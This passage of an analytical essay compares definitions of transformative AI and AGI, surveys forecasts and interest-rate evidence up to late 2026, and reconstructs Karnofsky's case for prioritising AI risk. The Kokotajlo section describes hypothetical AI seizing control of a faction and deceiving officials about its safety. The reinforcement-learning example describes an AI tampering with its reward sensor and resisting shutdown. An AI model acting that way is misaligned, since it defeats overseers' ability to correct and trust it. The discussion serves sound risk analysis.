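| Prepotent AI | Nobody deploys it | AI remakes the economy, but people could still reverse the change if they agreed to |

Some of these terms come closer than others to guaranteeing a transition. The later definition of high-level machine intelligence meets the work condition, because if AI can do every task more cheaply than people, it can do half of them. Such AI would fail to cause a transition only if people didn't use it.

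Purely cognitive AGI, without robots, might fail the work condition, contrary to what Karnofsky expected. On the earlier estimates, the work people can do from home accounts for well under half of the world's jobs and probably somewhat under half of its wages. His broader conclusion could still be right, because such an AI could design the robots or carry out much of the research for some other technology.

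The possibilities also fit into a simpler table, in which each cell has an example:

| | The world undergoes a transition | The world does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do nearly everything people can** | Firms and governments adopt it, and it does most of the world's work | Governments ban it, it costs $10 million a year to replace one worker, or customers and employers refuse to use it |
| **AI lacks many human abilities** | A system that can only design microbes is the main cause of an era of almost free food, fuel and medicine | A chess program beats every human player |

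AGI could exist without causing a transition, but this situation would often be temporary. If a system costs $10 million a year and the worker it would replace earns $50,000, the system is 200 times too expensive. If its cost halved every year, it would become competitive in under eight years. Firms might remain reluctant to adopt it for longer, but the first to do so would put pressure on their competitors. A ban could last indefinitely only if it held nearly everywhere, since any country that broke it could gain a large advantage.

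The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite evidence that present-day models can count as AGI, but add that no transformation comparable to the industrial revolution has occurred. They use AGI to mean AI that matches or surpasses people across a "wide range" of cognitive tasks, which is much easier to achieve than the "any intellectual task" of the definition Karnofsky quoted in 2016.

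The idea of narrow but transformative AI seemed more natural in 2016, when a Go-playing program was among the field's most famous successes. By 2023, Morris and colleagues listed several narrow systems that outperformed every human, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but none had brought about a transition. Extreme ability at one task is evidently not enough unless that task is a bottleneck for something enormous. Developers have also put much of their effort since then into general models, so the AI that transforms the world, if any does, may well be general too. Narrow AI still matters for risk because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, AI able to design a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before AGI.

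### What each kind of threshold is good for

A laboratory can test a system's ability before releasing it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each mental faculty with many tasks, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and reporting the share of people the AI outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have learned the answers in training, and an outside body should check both the tasks and the results. A government could write such a test into law and require safeguards before release.

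A law that used the short definition of transformative AI would apply only to AI that had already set off a transition. It might not take effect until decades after the transition began, because people might not recognize what was happening. People in 1800 could have known little about the consequences of the factories around them.

Testing before release works less well for a collection of systems than for a single one. Karnofsky expected PASTA to emerge gradually from many products, each with its own customers, until some set of them could together do all the work that scientific progress used to require of people. That set would have no single release date, and laboratories might never test it as a whole.

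An impact threshold has the advantage of describing what most people care about. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that terms such as AGI imply that only human-like or very general systems deserve much concern. A labour minister, for example, has little reason to care whether an AI can rotate shapes mentally as well as a teenager, except as a clue to what will happen to jobs. Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of mental faculties can't replace trials in which AI does real work from start to finish. They say such trials can help predict economic effects, while tests of faculties help explain why a system fails.

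### Does an impact definition mix two subjects?

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If AI has to replace a certain amount of labour to count as AGI, then laws, public opinion and ethical concerns help determine whether AGI has arrived. This point applies even more strongly to transformative AI. If two worlds had exactly the same AI systems, but governments in one prohibited their use, only the other world would have transformative AI under the short definition.

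This makes the term a poor measure of technical progress. It also makes forecasting harder, because forecasters have to predict politics and business as well as research. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought political factors mattered more than technological ones in determining whether surveillance would irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments. Machine learning experts have no special knowledge of those political factors.

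Karnofsky's reason for wanting the term implies an answer. He was choosing where to spend money, and began by asking how many people a development would affect and how deeply. That depends on society as well as on the technology. This answer works for a funder that wants to know how much is at stake. It is weaker once the funder has to choose between, say, technical research and work on laws, because then it needs to know which part of the danger comes from the machines and which from the people using them.

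Conditional definitions are a compromise that classifies AI by the effects it would have if it were used. Cotra asked how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable, and Critch and Krueger ask what would follow from deployment. Under these definitions, an AI can qualify even if it is banned. But applying them requires estimating how a hypothetical society would respond, which laboratory tests can't settle.

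Ability thresholds also depend on social facts. High-level machine intelligence must work "more cheaply than human workers", so a fall in wages could mean that a machine no longer qualifies, even if the machine itself has not changed. What counts as "economically valuable work" depends on what people will pay for. Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition partly for this reason, since artistic or emotional skill may have no clear price. Their own levels shift if people become more skilled. The two kinds of definition therefore differ only in degree, though the difference is still large. For example, a ban on AI could keep it from being transformative without changing any score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

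### How usage has drifted

Writers have increasingly used "transformative AI" to mean a level of ability. Open Philanthropy's guide to its work on AI had already mentioned systems that equal or exceed human intelligence. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues went further and defined transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform "every economically valuable task better than humans". In the next sentence, they quoted Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as if it described the same thing.

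None of Karnofsky's three conditions requires AI to be able to do everything, whereas Growiec and colleagues require it to be able to do every task. Their definition is nearly the same as the later version of high-level machine intelligence without the clause about cost. Their model includes an intermediate stage in which AI fully automates some essential tasks while others still need people. The world could go through a third great transition by Karnofsky's standard during that stage, but transformative AI would not yet have arrived under Growiec and colleagues' definition.

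Their choice makes sense because, in their equations, the economy behaves quite differently once AI can replace people in every essential task. Income then flows mainly to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They therefore favour taxing capital to pay everybody an income, or giving everybody a share of the capital itself. These conclusions depend on full automation. If narrow AI transformed the world by making energy almost free, firms would still need workers, wages might well rise, and the case for such policies would be much weaker. A reader who took "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense would apply the advice to situations it doesn't fit.

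The meaning of AGI has also changed, and the term has sometimes been defined by a threshold of impact. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone have earned billions without being generally intelligent. Moreover, $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so AI could meet this test and still be far from transformative. OpenAI has since given the term less prominence. The principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus more on present concerns than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

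In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can announce its arrival, which may move company valuations or trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on mental abilities, learning efficiency or DeepMind's levels. The result under an economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so others might score some differently. But better data about the same AI systems would not make the definitions agree, because they measure different things.

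Confusing the terms also distorts judgments about danger. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because an AI could threaten humanity's survival without most of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. They recommend looking for the smallest sets of abilities that would be enough to pose such a threat, such as very fast self-replication. Someone who waits for AGI before worrying could overlook a system that is very bad at most human tasks but extremely good at, say, replicating itself.

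Confusing the terms probably does the most harm in forecasting. In 2016 Karnofsky used surveys about high-level machine intelligence as evidence about transformative AI, but he noted that high-level machine intelligence was mostly the stricter concept, so transformative AI could well come sooner. Many readers treat a date for one as a date for the other. A date forecast for AGI can be too late for transformative AI if narrower systems are enough to bring about the transformation, or decades too early if people are slow to use what laboratories have built.

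## When the transition counts as begun: forecasts and the position in late 2026

Forecasters who agree on what transformative AI means can still disagree about which moment counts as the start of the transition. It could be when a system able to cause the transition exists, when people use that system widely, when nobody can steer the outcome any longer, or when the change appears in economic statistics. For steam power, these moments were far apart. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, British industry took decades to adopt steam, and world output began to grow much faster only around 1850.

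AI might not follow the same order. A system could escape its developers' control before they sold it to anyone, or governments might regulate a widely used system well enough to keep control of it long after growth accelerated.

As Muehlhauser read the 2016 definition, a transition can count as begun once AI's impact is more or less "locked in", well before the statistics show it. But people can still influence what form a large change takes after the change itself has become inevitable. By 1833 nobody could realistically have stopped British industrialisation, but that year Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills. A funder that wants to reduce the risks of AI therefore has most reason to care about when people will no longer be able to influence the form the transition takes.

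### Growth figures and the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo calls this moment the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that growth figures are a poor guide to it and criticises growth thresholds such as Cotra's.

Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but possibly from different ones, and each after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the relevant abilities develop together and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return is fairly likely to come first.

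One reason is cost. An AI system that costs $1 million a day could replace very few workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist, and the AI could end up directing the faction. Another reason is speed. To accelerate the whole economy, firms must design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

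An AI whose goals conflicted with its developers' might need to do even less. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, the AI would only have to help persuade officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would already believe. Growth could also stay normal if rival superpowers kept their best AI to themselves.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks people elsewhere could do little by then to prevent European dominance, although world output didn't accelerate noticeably for another century or more.

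A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the first rate would multiply a population about 4,000 times over 6,000 years, whereas the usual estimates for the world between 5000 BC and 1000 AD are nearer 50 times. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that growth in the leading countries is a better measure than growth worldwide.

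Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has used growth rates to describe how abruptly advanced AI might arrive, expects output to accelerate first. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo, who wasn't persuaded, reports Christiano's reasoning that firms could develop AI products so quickly that each generation would affect the economy before a much better one existed.

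Another objection is that there are many more ways to make money with AI than to take over the world, so some of the moneymaking uses should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to do about 30% of human tasks, and that the tasks needed for a takeover could easily be among them. His answer doesn't rule out an earlier warning from AI companies' share prices, which he considers a much better measure than world output. But he needs to show only that the two dates could be years apart, and none of the replies refutes that. Anyone who waited for 30% growth before working on safety might start too late.

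Cotra's threshold avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on how widely people use the software. But it doesn't cover the strategist that costs $1 million a day, which could take power without being able to speed up the economy.

### Karnofsky's 10% and Cotra's median

Karnofsky was forecasting the development of a system that met his longer definition, not its use or effects. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would yield a probability of at least 10% that such a system would be developed by 2036, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

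He looked first at surveys. The one he found most useful asked prominent AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, in the 2014 sense. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Both fell within his 20 years, even though he thought the survey's threshold was mostly stricter than his own. However, he suspected that the researchers had answered off the cuff. The researchers most enthusiastic about AI might have been more likely to take part, which would make the dates too early. Others might have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the money and people then pouring into the field, which would make the dates too late.

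He found trends even less useful. Studies that compared computers with the human brain implied that affordable machines might already match its processing power, or might do so within 20 years, but this is weak evidence of when anyone will know how to program such a machine to think.

Karnofsky therefore relied mostly on long discussions with three friends who were early in their careers as AI researchers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They considered whether each intellectual task would need its own breakthrough or a few general methods would be enough for most tasks. Recent progress in *deep learning*, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, favoured the view that a few general methods would be enough. In one image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Similar methods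 had worked for speech and the board game Go.

The three friends and three other young researchers then listed the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't reproduce. It wasn't clear that the list was long, or that any problem on it would require decades of trial and error. Their combined views suggested a chance of 10% or more.

This evidence was thin, because three friends are not a representative sample and outsiders couldn't check the unpublished conversations. Karnofsky acknowledged both points and didn't expect to convince many readers. But he hadn't chosen 10% merely because nobody could rule it out. He would have lowered his estimate if the researchers had found many more problems or given lower odds, and he gave 5% or less to other hopeful predictions, such as that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

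Four years later, Cotra based a forecast on an explicit model. Forecasters call the 2020 report *biological anchors* because it uses the brain as a reference point for how much computing power AI needs. Cotra estimated how many computations the brain performs each second, and from this how many it might take to train a transformative system. One estimate was the number a brain performs while a person grows up, and another was the number animals' brains performed over all of evolution. Cotra then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training and the size of developers' budgets to estimate when somebody could afford to train such a system.

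Estimates of the computation required differed enormously, so the forecast covered a very wide range of dates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that the median was 2050, with a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would not arrive until after 2100. In 2022, two years after the original forecast, Cotra revised the median to 2040, which shows that even a detailed model had done little to narrow the uncertainty.

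Open Philanthropy noted in a footnote to a later report that the framework's stated target was transformative AI, although forecasters could also use it for AGI. Readers could easily mistake the median for an AGI date.

### Forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026 the most discussed forecasts were about when AI would automate AI research. The main new evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

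The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tests of publicly available models also point to rapid improvement, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

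The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

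All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They use the term for AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to investigate and how. Another extended workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Most of the methods extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

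The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its improved *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than its April 2025 model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. METR's assessment changed their minds within three months. This may be a proper response to surprising evidence, but it suggests that the next surprise could move the dates by years again.

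The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position at about the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation.

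Erdil's date of 2040 and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 are for different events. Erdil's is for full automation, which presumably includes building, nursing and other physical work, whereas the group is forecasting the automation of research and other office work. Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, a much smaller disagreement than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests.

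The remaining disagreement is mostly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed supply of computers. Better AI would use the same chips more efficiently for research, which would produce still better AI. In Erdil's illustration, this might yield ten years of progress in six months. He doubts that the evidence justifies high confidence in such a feedback loop. Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI has automated the whole research process.

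| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | A system meets the longer 2016 definition | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Software could make world output grow ten times as fast | Median 2050, then 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
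| Patel, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and none gives a date for wide use or a visible change in the economy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole sequence a 34% chance.

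*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) takes the first step seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everybody out of work. If Narayanan is right, the AI Futures Project could be correct about 2027 and the transition might still take decades.

### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake on what happens after a laboratory succeeds, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed inferring investors' expectations from *real interest rates* (interest rates after inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings, so the test should work whether investors expect AI to be wonderful or catastrophic.

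A standard version of the reasoning is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If everybody were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues counted AI as transformative if it caused either explosive growth or human extinction. They found that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth, though they warn that the observations overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. Share prices are a less reliable guide, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

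In their original post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test is much worse at detecting small probabilities. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, and investors see a 10% chance that AI will by then have made the money useless to them, either by making them enormously rich or killing them. If their other expectations stay the same, they will pay at most 10% less for the bond. That raises its yearly return by only about 0.35 percentage points, an increase that many other things could also cause. A 50% chance would add up to 2.3 points. For a ten-year bond, the maximum increases are about 1 point and 7 points. Long-term rates could therefore show that investors think transformative AI is likely soon, but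 if investors saw only a chance like Karnofsky's 10%, it could easily go undetected.

Interest rates might instead fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The model allows for differences between people, which matter because workers who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more. An earlier post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some kinds of growth may discourage saving less than others.

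In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Rates then rose, and Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year American rates since February came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

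The rise fits the test's prediction but could have other causes. Robertson linked it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, which would raise rates even if nobody expected a transformation. In *An Invidious Choice?*, Fraser Jenkins (2026) thinks distrust of governments' finances is as likely an explanation as future growth.

The evidence from the autumn is mixed. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, observed that long-term American yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and concluded that government deficits had caused the earlier rise in yields. But when AI shares fell in October, yields tumbled as investors rushed into safer assets, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reports that over November as a whole, inflation-linked bonds lost more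 than ordinary government bonds, and expected American inflation over the next ten years fell from 2.36% to 2.15%. This implies that real rates rose while investors were becoming gloomier about AI, whereas under the test they should have fallen if AI were driving them.

Fraser Jenkins puts real yields at just over 2%, which ordinary growth can easily explain. Chow and colleagues' framework implies that ten-year real yields should be several points higher if investors shared the AI Futures Project's forecasts and expected explosive growth or extinction to follow. Most investors evidently don't expect that, though they could be wrong.

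### The three conditions of 2016

Karnofsky wrote the longer definition partly so that people could judge whether transformative AI had arrived. AI in late 2026 doesn't fully meet any of the definition's three conditions, although it comes much closer to meeting some parts of them than any system did in 2016.

The research condition is partly met as far as ability goes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line"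 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

AI can therefore do research that mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 160 years. But a person guided this work, and mathematics needs no laboratory experiments, unlike most research on new medicines or sources of energy.

AI research lies somewhere in between, because it needs experiments but can run them on computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models did better, but they already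 knew of the method.

One method is a small sample, and Owen (2026), in the longer report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, calls the results early evidence. The results are compatible with METR's estimate, since AI can greatly speed up a team of researchers without being able to replace it. The research condition is not fully met, because AI needs human help with such work and no technology that it could develop has yet brought about a transition.

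The work condition is unmet, but AI has moved towards it quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

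That is still far from half of the world's jobs or wages. If AI could do 41.3% of the work in the 18% of jobs that people could do from home, it would cover about 7% of the world's jobs. Even if those workers earned half of all wages, AI would cover only about 21% of wages. Both figures are probably too high because, unlike most jobs, a freelance project has a clear brief and end.

Tests on ordinary office work also show a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

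Economic effects can lag even where AI is most useful. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Economists expect this kind of bottleneck to limit growth. Productivity and employment figures couldn't settle the work condition, because it depends on what AI can do, not on how much it is used. If scores on the index kept rising as fast as they have, AI could do nearly all of the index's projects within a year or two, but the jobs test would still require cheap and capable robots.

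The direct condition is also unmet, though armed forces already rely on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei, whose company makes Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision about a strike. AI has therefore made choosing targets much faster, but that falls short of a weapon that chooses them on its own.

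Surveillance is harder to assess because governments keep much of it secret. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic asked the American government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The refusal leaves both uses possible but doesn't show that either has happened. A lasting change in how countries fight or watch their citizens could make AI narrowly transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense without coming near Karnofsky's threshold.

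## The argument from the size of the change to the priority of the risk

AI in late 2026 does not meet the 2016 definition, but Open Philanthropy never planned to wait until it did. In the second of his May 2016 posts, Karnofsky argued that the prospect of transformative AI was already reason enough to make its risks a priority. He didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

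1. AI could bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. The chance that such AI will arrive within about 20 years is at least 10%.
3. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe, through misuse or by accident.
4. Work done now can make the catastrophe less likely.
5. Few people are doing that work.
6. The risks of AI should therefore rank above most other causes.

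Karnofsky meant that AI was far more important than the vast majority of causes, though he thought a few others might equal it. His "bet" on AI for 2016 was mainly senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money. He promised a formal review after about a year.

### From a large change to a dangerous one

The first premise does not establish the third, because the definition of transformative AI covers the size of the change, not whether it would be for the worse. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to do mostly good, for example through better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. He also expected many people to be intensely aware of the dangers by the time transformative AI was close, and to work on reducing them.

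Suppose two technologies will each change the world as much as industry did. One will turn out well whatever anybody does, while the other has a one in ten chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship. Only the second carries a risk that a funder could try to reduce. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on a large gap between the good and bad outcomes, and on some way to make the bad ones less likely. He did mention the gap, saying he could think of nothing else as likely to be as transformative on a similar time scale that also had "such a significant potential difference between best- and worst-case imaginable outcomes".

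Misuse could make almost any transformative AI dangerous, even one with no goals of its own. If AI greatly speeds up the development of a powerful technology, a dictator or a terrorist group might get hold of it, and Karnofsky thought the possible damage was "nearly limitless".

A catastrophic accident requires a more specific kind of system, one that pursues goals with a lot of autonomy and power. Karnofsky's example is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A much more capable program with access to the outside world might discover that it could alter the sensor that reports the reward to always show the maximum. It would then maximise its reward by also preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. This would correctly solve the problem its designers set, but not in the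 way they wanted. Testing might not reveal this behaviour, because the program might discover the solution only after becoming more sophisticated and seeing far more of the world.

By contrast, an AI that only suggested experiments to crop scientists could transform the world without being able to cause an accident of this sort. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would take precautions. The people he had talked to disagreed widely, and he thought he might change his mind within a year.

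### An expected-value example

Karnofsky did not publish a calculation, but his argument has the form of one:

expected deaths prevented = T × C × R × D

T is the chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years. C is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody funds a particular safety programme. R is the share of C that the programme would remove, and D is the number of people the catastrophe would kill.

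The example below uses Karnofsky's two figures for T, 10% and the more cautious 1%. D is 1.1 billion, the 15% of humanity that Muehlhauser guessed might be enough to derail progress. The other numbers, including the programme's $100 million cost, are illustrative.

| | With T at 10% | With T at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| C, chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives | 5% | 5% |
| R, share of that chance the programme removes | 1% | 1% |
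| D, deaths | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Expected deaths prevented | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| Cost per death prevented | About $1,800 | About $18,000 |

The safe grant in Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving prevented 500 deaths for $1 million, or one for every $2,000. On these numbers, the AI programme is slightly better than the safe grant if T is 10%, and about nine times worse if T is 1%. This fits with Karnofsky's statement that without the 10% estimate, he would probably still have made AI a focus area, but not such a high priority.

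Since the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones people know least about. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the 10% column:

| Input | Illustrative range | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1% to 50% | 5,500 to 275,000 |
| C | 0.5% to 20% | 5,500 to 220,000 |
| R | 0.001% to 2% | 55 to 110,000 |
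| D | 1.1 billion to 8 billion | 55,000 to 400,000 |

Varying R, how much the work helps, changes the result by a factor of 2,000, far more than varying any other input. Forecasters have put a lot of effort into estimating T, but R could easily matter more. R could also be negative. Karnofsky worried that publicity about the risks could lead to badly designed regulation or turn AI researchers against the whole subject.

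The result changes even more if future generations count. Suppose extinction is ten times less likely than the smaller catastrophe, so that C is 0.5%, but would prevent a trillion future lives. The same programme then saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $20 each. Even if T is only 1%, the cost is $200 per life, a tenth of the safe grant's. Someone who accepts these assumptions can therefore be quite wrong about when transformative AI will arrive and still rank its risks first.

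### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they expect delays at each stage.

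Electricity is one precedent for a slow transition. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects that AI may rival steam and electricity but that its full economic effect will take time.

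None of this contradicts the first two premises, since the 2016 definition allows a slow transition and Karnofsky's forecast was about development, not use. But slow diffusion would make a catastrophe less likely by giving people time to notice and correct problems.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most eager users matter more than the average ones. It names three groups whose use of AI would matter most: AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Hospitals may take years to approve a new diagnostic system, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis.

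In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Slow adoption is much less reassuring about misuse than about employment, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works.

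Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend *resilience*, improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, and governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which would restrict who can have powerful AI, because the techniques are widely known and because everybody would depend on a single barrier. They later added, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that resilience also matters for more diffuse harms.

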